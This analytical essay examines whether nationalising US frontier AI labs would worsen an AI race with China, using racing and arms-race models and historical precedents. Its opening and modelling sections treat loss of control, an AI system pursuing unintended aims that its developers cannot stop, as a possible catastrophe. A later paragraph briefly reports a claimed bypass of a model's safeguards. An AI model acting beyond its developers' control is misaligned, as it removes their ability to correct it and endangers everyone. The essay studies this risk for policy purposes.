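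A government's incentives differ less from a company's when the possible catastrophe is larger. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. If that killed everyone, the company's managers and shareholders would die too, and limited liability would not protect them. A government also has little reason of its own to count damage in other countries. Individual officials make its decisions, and a minister who cut short a safety test might have left office before the consequences appeared.

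Critics of nationalisation can accept that a state has more to lose than a company from a catastrophe and still expect it to race harder, because it also has more to lose from a rival's victory. Nationalisation could raise both the harm from failure and the value of winning, as the developer sees them, so its effect on racing depends on which rises more.

### States that seek security and states that seek gain

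The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes states that seek security from states that seek gain. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has, and would leave its rivals alone if it felt safe. A gain-seeking state wants more territory, influence or status than its safety requires.

A state might race to build AGI for security or for gain. A security-seeking state fears what its rival would do with the technology, so it would lose most of its reason to hurry if it became convinced that the rival would do it little harm. A gain-seeking state wants what victory would bring, and a harmless rival would only make victory easier. Reassurance can therefore slow a state programme only if the government is seeking security.

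A company is closer to a gain seeker, since it normally wants to grow even when nobody threatens it. But it mostly wants customers, and it has no army. Nationalisation might replace the company with a security seeker that commands armed forces. Whether this intensified the race would depend on how frightened the government was.

Some motives do not fit either category easily. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish the claim that racing serves a country's own interest from the claim that the country's victory would be better for the world, for example because a liberal democracy would be less likely to abuse its power. A government that believed the second claim might see itself as purely defensive, but promises that it would be safe would not persuade it to stop racing.

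### A model of racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues model the choice between two states that could each build superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. Pausing means taking full precautions, after which one of the two eventually succeeds safely. Racing is faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The choice depends on four variables:

- **The lead, Δ**, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
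- **The winner's advantage, W**, is how much more the first state to succeed gains than the second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of loss of control, C**, is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states.
- **Uncertainty, σ**, affects how often the weaker state wins.

W has much the same role as enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but here a catastrophe can be far worse than total defeat. σ measures how loosely capability determines the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always wins.

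The model is about states, but its logic also applies to nationalisation, because that changes whose estimates of W and C guide the work.

### An illustration with two equal states

Suppose, to simplify, that the two states are level and that a state racing alone is certain to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 1, or a safe loss, worth 1 − W. The average is 1 − W/2. A state that races while its rival pauses gets an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing therefore pays only if

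0.85 − 0.15C > 1 − W/2.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), pausing is worth 0.5, and racing is better than pausing as long as C is below 2.33. If W = 0.4, pausing is worth 0.8, and racing is better only if C is below 0.33. So it takes much less fear of catastrophe to make a state hold back if it expects to do fairly well in second place.

These thresholds explain how a more worried developer can also be more reckless. A company for which W is 0.4 and C is 0.5 would pause if its rival did. Suppose a government takes over the company and considers a catastrophe four times as bad, so that C is 2. If the government also believes that W is 1, it races.

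The size of the risk matters as much as these values. The 15% figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more. If W = 1 and officials thought racing carried only a 5% risk, they would race unless C exceeded 9. At a 30% risk, the threshold would fall to 0.67. Ryan Carey's complaint that the government knew much less than the leading companies about existential risk is therefore relevant to racing, because a government could value human survival highly and still race if it underestimated the danger.

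So far we have assumed that the rival pauses. If it races instead, a state that pauses is certain to lose in this simplified case and gets 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C. A state that also races wins half the time and gets 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% either way, because a racing state wins in both cases. Racing is therefore better by 0.425W, however large C is. Two governments may race because neither trusts the other to stop, even if both dread losing control of AI and would prefer a joint pause.

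### Leads and uncertainty in the full model

In the full model, a state that races alone improves its chances but may still lose. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. In "Subversion" the frontrunner pauses and only the laggard races. Their formulas give these ranges of C for each situation:

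| Case | Both race | Trust problem | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| Level, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Never | Above 5.91 |
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Never | Above 2.16 |
| Lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

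The last column differs from the simplified case. If C is high enough, a state will pause even while its rival races, because it still has some chance of winning safely and would rather not add to the danger. When uncertainty (σ) rises from 0.1 to 0.2, racing improves a state's chances by less, and the value of C at which both states pause without needing to trust each other falls from 8.86 to 2.16.

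A longer lead can make a joint pause easier or harder, depending on C. If C is 5, two evenly matched states face a trust problem, but a lead of 0.2 solves it because the frontrunner then pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard does better by pausing too. If C is 2, the same lead makes a joint pause impossible. The laggard would win only 12% of the time if both states paused, but 38% of the time if it raced alone, and it does not fear catastrophe enough to give up that advantage. When only the laggard races, the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, still lower than the 15% when both race.

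So if a merger lengthened the American lead, the benefit would depend partly on how much the Chinese government feared losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states assign the same value to C, and leave differing beliefs for later work. They also give each state only two choices, although a real government could keep developing AI while spending more on safety.

They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as more harmful, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit the following month, and the network of safety institutes that followed in 2024. These examples all predate the American change of course in 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes Vice President Vance warning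 a Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and a failed attempt in Congress to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years. A new administration can change a state programme's estimate of C within weeks.

### Would the winner dominate?

People who assign a high value to W usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would provide one. A country with very advanced AI might well defeat one that had only today's systems, but its real rival would probably be only slightly behind. They imagine a series of capability levels in which a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but a lead of one level would never be decisive.

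A lead of 15 levels would be hard to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, making it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. Followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal its weights. A country would also have to turn better software into military strength, which may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

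The record so far fits these doubts. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In late 2026 Amodei estimated that the leading American models were still rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But past gaps may be a poor guide if AI systems begin to do most AI research. Each generation could then speed up work on the next, and a lead of a few months might grow quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, so perhaps no government would be able to use the advantage. That argument concerns the risk of racing more than how much the winner would gain, but it is also a reason to pause.

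They show the effect of these doubts in a table of payoffs. A supporter of racing might give a state 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers a state still never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against one that races. Restraint needs some further advantage, such as a lower chance of extinction or, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, rivals racing less when they see others holding back.

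Beliefs about W can therefore change a government's decision even if its values stay the same. In the simplified case with two equal states, suppose an official sees a 30% chance that winning brings total dominance (W = 1) and a 70% chance that it brings only a modest benefit (W = 0.2). The average is 0.44, so against a pausing rival the official should race only if C is below about 0.47. An official who planned for the worst case would use W = 1 and race whenever C is below 2.33. Defence ministries have good reasons to plan for the worst case, because they get no second chance after a defeat. If nationalisation moved AI policy into a defence ministry, the same evidence might lead to more racing.

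### Who tells the government that it is in a race

Companies also influence what officials believe is at stake in an AI race. Abiri argues that the story of a race persists because it helps technology companies avoid oversight and gives politicians a simple story. In a submission on national AI policy, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-associated actors almost entirely constructed the idea that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. The paper compares this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

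If these accounts are right, nationalisation might remove one source of pressure to race, because a state laboratory would have no shareholders and no regulator to lobby. But its directors would need money from Congress every year, and they would have even better access to officials and secret intelligence than company lobbyists have now. They could use the Chinese threat to defend their budget, just as companies have used it to resist regulation. Independent experts could test the directors' claims only if the programme let them see the evidence.

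### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, a company's aims conflicted directly with a government's. Anthropic had already brought its model Claude into classified government systems, and it supported lawful national-security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused these limits. According to the Cairo Review, the argument for refusing was that a supplier should not have a categorical veto over lawful military uses of its product. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

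Here the company wanted more limits than the state did, which supports Carey's view of their priorities. But they disagreed about how the military could use a finished model, and Anthropic's conditions would not have slowed development of the next one. The Pentagon might also have refused because it preferred to set its own rules, so its refusal doesn't prove that it would have been careless with autonomous weapons.

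Anthropic's limits also did not cover much of what would worry China. They protected Americans from surveillance, and the Cairo Review mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The review also criticises Anthropic for claiming both that advanced AI needs strong safety governance and that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. So a private company can resist its own government over some uses of AI and still help it compete abroad.

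In June, by contrast, the government was more cautious than the company. It directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, a publicly available model, because it believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. But the government's caution was about who could use a powerful model. A government could be very strict about access and still want its own programme to advance as fast as possible.

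### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Companies have also proposed slowing development itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the key passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

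On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* considers AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. From the commercial perspective, it says competition brings progress and choice and protects against concentrated power. From the national perspective, it says countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems. The proposed limits come from the human perspective, which neither a company nor a defence ministry exists to represent.

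These announcements suggest that private companies can do something other than race. Anthropic gave up time that its competitors could use, much as the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model pauses while the laggard continues. But the sacrifice was limited, since Anthropic delayed only one training run and planned to start it in January. OpenAI gave up little by proposing its limits, because they depended on agreement among laboratories.

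The companies may also have had commercial reasons. Karpf's criticism of Amodei's September essay, that the firm calling for a slower race was winning it, also applies to the November announcement. A leading company can benefit if everyone slows down, and a reputation for safety may attract customers. Commercial competition did not stop, and Amodei's November essay still described the leading American companies as in a race.

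Both companies wanted governments to do what neither company could do alone. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement of AI. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. These requests fit the trust problem in the model, since a company that would accept a general slowdown may still refuse to slow down alone.

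None of these cases shows how the US government would behave if it owned the laboratories. In 2026 it could demand access to models or restrict their release, but private managers still decided when to start a training run. A president in charge of a state programme could delay every major American training run with one order, which no chief executive can do. That president would also receive the intelligence reports about China and would take the blame if China developed advanced AI first.

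## How a rival government reads and answers a state programme

Chinese officials reading intelligence reports about an American state programme could not know what the president privately wanted. They would have to infer it from what they could see, such as who used the programme's models, how much it kept secret and what politicians said it was for. Forethought suggested that China might respond to an American merger by speeding up its own work, and how strongly it responded would depend on how Beijing interpreted these signs.

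Even a purely defensive programme could provoke a response, because the steps one state takes to protect itself can make another feel less safe. The political scientist John Herz described this security dilemma in 1950 as a vicious circle, in which fear of attack drives each group to seek more power, which frightens the others into doing the same.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that many of the things a state does for its own safety also threaten its neighbours, whereas a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its sea lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet too, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would allow the German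 army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half correct, because Germany did intend its fleet for use against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed German trade already was.

Jervis thinks states generally underestimate how much they threaten others. He adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that trusts the current president must still consider the next one, who would inherit the whole programme.

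### Why AI makes the dilemma worse

According to Jervis, the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. He combines these two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Arms races are likely, and each side has reasons to strike first | Rivalry continues, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
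| **Attack and defence look different** | Aggression is possible, but it gives warning | Peaceful states have little reason to race |

Fortifications are the classic example of arms that look defensive, because they cannot occupy foreign territory. Few AI systems look defensive in this way. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, describe civilian and military AI as often functionally identical. AI is also hard to count, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* contrasts AI with planes and missiles in this respect, and adds that assessments of what AI systems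 can do are imprecise and often wrong.

AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table. Whether it belongs on the left or the right is disputed, and governments' beliefs may matter more than the truth. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the RAND collection, argues that a state might act on the fear that its rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

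Governments also differ in how long they think they can safely wait. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to remain safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. A Chinese government that expected the first superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage would be in the supporters' position and have to respond to early, ambiguous signs.

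All of this already applies to privately owned AI. American companies build general-purpose models, and some of these companies work for the Pentagon. Nationalisation would affect the dilemma only by changing what China could see or what it inferred.

### What a rival would see

If the United States nationalised AI research, China would learn little about American capability, since the chips and researchers would be the same as the day before. It would learn that the government now controlled them, but this would have little effect if Chinese officials already assumed that American companies do what Washington asks.

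Ending commercial sales would alarm rivals more. Jervis observes that when a state builds transport links, others worry more if the links have no commercial value, because the only plausible reason for them is then military. Similarly, a data centre that serves only the government lacks the obvious peaceful explanation that millions of paying customers would provide, even if it is doing medical research. A state programme that kept selling its models abroad would preserve some of this reassurance.

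Military customers would make the programme look more threatening to China, and how much more would depend on what they bought. The Pentagon already uses private models, so another contract for office software would reveal little. A programme that tested its models mainly on cyberattacks or on tracking submarines would look like preparation for war.

Secrecy can alert a rival to a state programme. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing articles on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that April to warn, correctly, that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A similar halt in publication would be weaker evidence today, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no sign yet of the level of secrecy that surrounded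 the nuclear arms race, so a sudden move to classified sites would still stand out.

Governments also classify research for defensive reasons. Aschenbrenner wanted secure sites so that China could not steal model weights, but Chinese intelligence would see only that the Americans had something to hide. Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a suspicious analyst could easily apply that rule to a hidden model.

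Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, sees this kind of uncertainty as the main danger. She fears a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster but more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed as the problem because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. A secret, rushed state programme would be dangerous on both accounts.

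When a government publishes its budget, a rival can see how much it would have to spend to match it. Jervis accepts that how much a state spends is important evidence of its intentions when its weapons reveal little, but warns that a frightened state may also spend heavily. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what more arms could be for. A rival would have reason to ask the same question if an American leader who was well ahead in AI asked Congress for another trillion dollars. The companies' spending is also public, but Chinese officials can attribute it to the hope of profit.

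The programme's declared goal would probably matter most to a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that advocates of an American superintelligence project have given China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Its example is an essay in which Amodei hoped that AI would bring democracies "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei runs a private company, so rhetoric can alarm rivals even without nationalisation. But Beijing can dismiss a businessman's essay more easily than a presidential order with the same aim. It is less clear whether Beijing would believe a declaration of peaceful aims.

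In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz calls the American case for racing a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. According to the post, the Chinese Communist Party in early 2025 treated AI as one of several major priorities and was interested mostly in particular applications. An American project aimed at dominance might therefore create the Chinese competitor used to justify it. Barnett and Scher list "less international provocation" among the advantages of leaving development to companies. A government that took over development would keep most of that advantage if it left commercial products on sale and made no claim to dominance. It could lose the advantage even by contracting with private firms, if the contract's stated purpose was to defeat China.

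### Richardson's equation

Once a rival has responded, the first state may respond in turn. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, tried to describe this process mathematically. His model, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews, has one equation for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

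x is the first country's level of arms and y is its rival's. The left-hand side of each equation is how fast that country's arms grow. The reaction strength, k, is how much the first country adds in response to its rival's arms. Fatigue, a, is how much the burden of its existing arms slows further arming. Grievance, g, covers everything that would make it arm even if its rival had no weapons. For the second country, l, b and h have the same meanings as k, a and g.

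If the two countries are identical, they settle where growth stops. Setting x = y and dx/dt = 0 gives (a − k)x = g, so each country ends with

x = g/(a − k).

With a = 1 and g = 1, a reaction strength k of 0.5 leads to an arms level of 2. The level rises to 5 if k is 0.8, and to 10 if k is 0.9. A modest increase in suspicion can have a large effect because each country reacts to the other's reaction. If k reaches 1, fatigue can no longer stop the process, and both countries arm without limit. If the countries differ, the balance is stable when ab > kl.

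An American takeover might change only some of these numbers. Suppose that x is the American level and y the Chinese one, and that the two countries start out identical, with reaction strengths of 0.5 and every other value equal to 1. Solving the pair of equations gives these results:

| Change | American level | Chinese level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| China's reaction strength rises to 0.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
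| China's grievance rises to 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| American fatigue falls to 0.8 | 2.73 | 2.36 |
| Both reaction strengths rise to 0.8 | 5 | 5 |

If only China becomes more suspicious, the United States still ends up with more arms, although its own attitudes have not changed. State funding could also reduce fatigue, because a government can raise taxes or borrow to continue work that a company would have to stop when its investors lost patience. If this made the American effort easier to sustain, both countries would arm more heavily even if neither feared the other more than before.

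Secrecy would enter the model as a delay. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, assume that countries respond to past arms levels, because intelligence work, parliamentary debates and building factories all take time. They find that a long enough delay makes an otherwise stable balance unstable, and that the longest safe delay is a third of what an earlier analysis had suggested. For two identical countries with a = 1, their formula for this limit simplifies to π/[2(1 + k)]. If the unit of time is a year, the limit is about 12.6 months when k is 0.5 and 10.5 months when k is 0.8. Beyond it, arms levels swing up and down instead of settling. A state programme that hid its progress would therefore lengthen the delay, and if it also raised suspicion, it would lower the limit. Faria and Martynyuk say that peace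 is impossible beyond the limit, but their mathematics does not show this, because the equations include arms levels but no decision to go to war.

### What the letters would mean for AI

For AI, x and y could be each country's spending on military AI, or the computing power it devotes to its most capable models. Then k would be the extra American effort that each unit of Chinese effort provokes, and g would be everything else that raises American effort, such as economic ambition, prestige or an agency's lobbying for a bigger budget. Nobody has measured k or g for AI, and doing so would be hard because companies buy chips for many purposes and the period of serious rivalry is short. The numbers above illustrate how the mechanism works but don't estimate its size.

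The evidence that rivals respond to each other's military spending is also weak for ordinary weapons. Richardson tested his model on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as it would in an unstable race. But Smith points out that two budgets can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because both countries fear a third. He concludes that there is limited statistical evidence for stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan were among the better examples. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 seemed to fit the model, but the relationship appears to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries or alliances that people commonly describe as arms races, and found that in most of them the two sides' spending was statistically independent.

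These results count against the idea that governments automatically match each other's budgets. Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The results are weaker evidence about a single dramatic programme, because a state might ignore small changes in its rival's total spending and still respond to a new bomb.

One assumption of Richardson's model may also not hold for AI. Smith cites an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that the model stops working for technologies with increasing returns, where each advance makes the next one easier. There may then be two stable levels of armament, and an agreement could move both countries from the higher to the lower. The leader's advantage also tends to grow, which encourages weaker rivals to look for other weapons instead of competing directly. AI research could follow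 this pattern if AI systems take over more of it, and China might then respond to an American programme with something other than a copy.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The nearest precedent in computing began in October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented plans for a "Fifth Generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The machines were meant to use many processors at once to reason and understand human language. The ministry launched the project in 1982, and companies such as Fujitsu and Hitachi lent researchers to a central institute. The government spent a little more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million, over ten years.

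Three foreign programmes followed. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its goals included a self-driving military vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. Britain began the Alvey programme the same year, with £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public money. The European Community followed in 1984 with ESPRIT, whose first phase cost about 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it from industry. At the exchange rates of the time, the three programmes together cost more than $2.5 billion.

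Japan's Fifth Generation project is good evidence that a state programme can provoke others before it has produced anything. The reasoning computers it planned to build did not exist in 1983, so DARPA and the Europeans were responding to a plan, a budget and the reputation of the ministry behind them. The project was civilian and published its results, but the Americans still answered with a military programme.

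State backing was only one cause of these responses. Japanese companies had recently taken most of the world market for the newest memory chips, and without that success the ministry's promises would have been easier to ignore. The responses also had domestic sponsors. DARPA's managers wanted a large computing programme for their own reasons, and the Japanese challenge helped them get money from Congress. The European Commission had already been talking to the biggest European electronics firms, which worried about IBM as well as Japan. In Richardson's model, some of the spending came from the constant terms g and h rather than from a reaction to Japan.

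The exchange over Japan's Fifth Generation computing project did not become a spiral. Japan did not double its budget in reply to DARPA, and when the project ended in 1992 without the promised breakthrough, the trade ministry started nothing on the same scale to replace it. Japan, the United States and western Europe were also allies, so none of them had to fear an attack by the others.

### The Soviet bomb after Hiroshima

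The Soviet Union had such fears. Mateusz's post attributes the Soviet nuclear arsenal to the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet project began before the bombing. Soviet spies reported on British atomic research in 1941, Stalin's government ordered its physicists to resume work on uranium in September 1942, and Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory in 1943.

For the next two years the Soviet project stayed small, even as Soviet intelligence learned more about the Manhattan Project. The American project had almost every feature that might alarm a rival, since it was secret, ran under military command and cost about $2 billion. Yet before August 1945 the Soviet response did not grow beyond a laboratory.

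The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August, Stalin's government put the Soviet atomic project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, head of the interior ministry, and gave the project first claim on labour and materials. By 1950 the CIA estimated that at least 330,000 people worked on it, most of them in mining. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, when the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date.

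The sequence suggests that the demonstrated weapon mattered much more than the state programme behind it. However, the war ended in the same month. Until 1945 the Soviet Union had been fighting for survival and had little to spare for a speculative weapon, so peace alone would probably have brought some of the acceleration. But the timing fits a response to Hiroshima too closely for peace to be the whole explanation.

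Private ownership of the American bomb programme would have done little to reassure Stalin. Companies such as DuPont built and ran important parts of the Manhattan Project, and a bomb made entirely by private companies would have done the same damage to Hiroshima. If AI follows this pattern, China would react most strongly after a clear demonstration of military power, whoever owned the laboratory.

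### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

Britain helped build the American bomb, sending its leading atomic scientists to the United States under an agreement of August 1943. A year later, Roosevelt promised Churchill that the cooperation would continue after the war. But on 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It gave a new civilian commission control of atomic research, made the government the sole owner of fissile material, and stopped the exchange of atomic secrets with every other country, including Britain.

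In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The Labour government spent about £100 million on atomic work without a debate in Parliament, and Britain tested the bomb on 3 October 1952.

The US government had controlled the atomic project since 1942, and the McMahon Act of 1946 mainly moved it from the army to civilians. For Britain, the act's main effect was to cut off access to American atomic research, so Britain's decision to build its own bomb is not a clear case of nationalisation leading to proliferation. British ministers did not expect an American attack. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with a British flag on it so that no future foreign secretary would be lectured by an American secretary of state, as he had just been.

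Even the loss of access may have mattered less than it seems, because Britain had set up its own atomic research centre and begun planning a reactor to make plutonium before Truman signed the act. Exclusion certainly made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build, because British scientists had to rediscover what the Americans already knew. It also removed the main argument for relying on Washington. After the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, Britain based its later warheads partly on American designs.

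Private American companies sell their AI models in Britain, France and Japan. If a US state programme ended those sales, it could push these allies to build their own models, which would increase the number of national programmes. A state programme that kept sharing its models with allies would avoid this, while strict export controls on private companies might have the same effect as ending sales.

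### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

Private achievements also provoke governments, which is the best evidence against blaming nationalisation for arms racing. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

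If this account is right, a private company's game-playing program prompted a foreign government to act, as Japan's ministry had in 1981. The evidence is mainly the order of events and the recollections of people close to Chinese policy. Two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* in 2017 that the match against Lee Sedol had been a Sputnik moment. They were in a position to know the mood among officials, but may not have known why the State Council acted.

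The Chinese plan had other causes too. The State Council had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. In October 2016 the White House published a strategy for federal AI research. The Chinese plan mentions that the major developed countries were issuing AI policies to strengthen their competitiveness and national security. Some of the stimulus may therefore have come from governments. AlphaGo probably made the plan more urgent and more ambitious, but nobody can say by how much.

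Rivals would still react to the work of AI laboratories even if they stayed private. In January 2025 the private Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. A fair estimate of the effect of nationalisation would therefore count only the reaction that a takeover added. That added reaction would be largest where a private model had caused little alarm until the government took it off the market and announced that it was for defeating China.

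## Whether a programme presented as serving all humanity would calm rivals

If China would react most strongly to a programme announced as a way to defeat it, an American government might calm China by presenting its programme as serving all humanity, which is called cosmopolitan framing. The questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested such a project for this reason, with recruits from every nation and public commitments on how it would use AGI.

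The proposal includes both statements and actions, and a rival would learn much more from the actions. Scholars of international relations use "cheap talk" for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker. A government that wanted to dominate the world would have good reason to call its programme a gift to humanity, because rivals who believed this would be slower to respond. A costly signal is an act that such a government would be unlikely to perform. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the act has to be against a dishonest government's interests, but may do no harm to an honest one's.

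### How much a speech should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule measures how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that an American programme seeks dominance, and the president then gives a speech about serving all humanity. Suppose also that benign governments always give this speech, and governments seeking dominance give it 90% of the time. Out of 100 governments, half of each kind, 50 benign ones and 45 dominance-seekers would give it. The officials should therefore lower their estimate from 50% to 45/95, or about 47%.

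Now suppose the United States lets foreign inspectors into its data centres instead. If benign governments accept inspection 80% of the time and dominance-seekers 10%, then out of 50 of each, 40 benign governments and 5 dominance-seekers would accept. The chance that a government that accepts is a dominance-seeker is therefore 5/45, or 11%. If the speech came first, inspection would lower the chance from 47% to 10%, so the speech would lower the final figure by only about one percentage point.

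On the same numbers, 10 benign governments and 45 dominance-seekers would refuse inspection, so a refusal raises the chance that a government seeks dominance to 82%. Openly declaring a race for dominance can have a similar effect. If a tenth of benign governments and half of dominance-seekers would do so, a declaration raises the chance to 83%. A government can therefore frighten its rivals with a speech much more easily than it can reassure them with one.

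### Promises from a country that is gaining power

The result depends heavily on the assumption that dominance-seekers rarely accept inspection. Yoder argues that a rising state with hostile aims has strong reasons to cooperate while still weak, since cooperation lets it keep growing without opposition. In the early 2000s, American observers saw China cooperating but knew that it would have done so whether its long-term aims were friendly or hostile. If 60% of dominance-seekers would accept inspection to gain time, accepting it lowers China's suspicion only to 43%.

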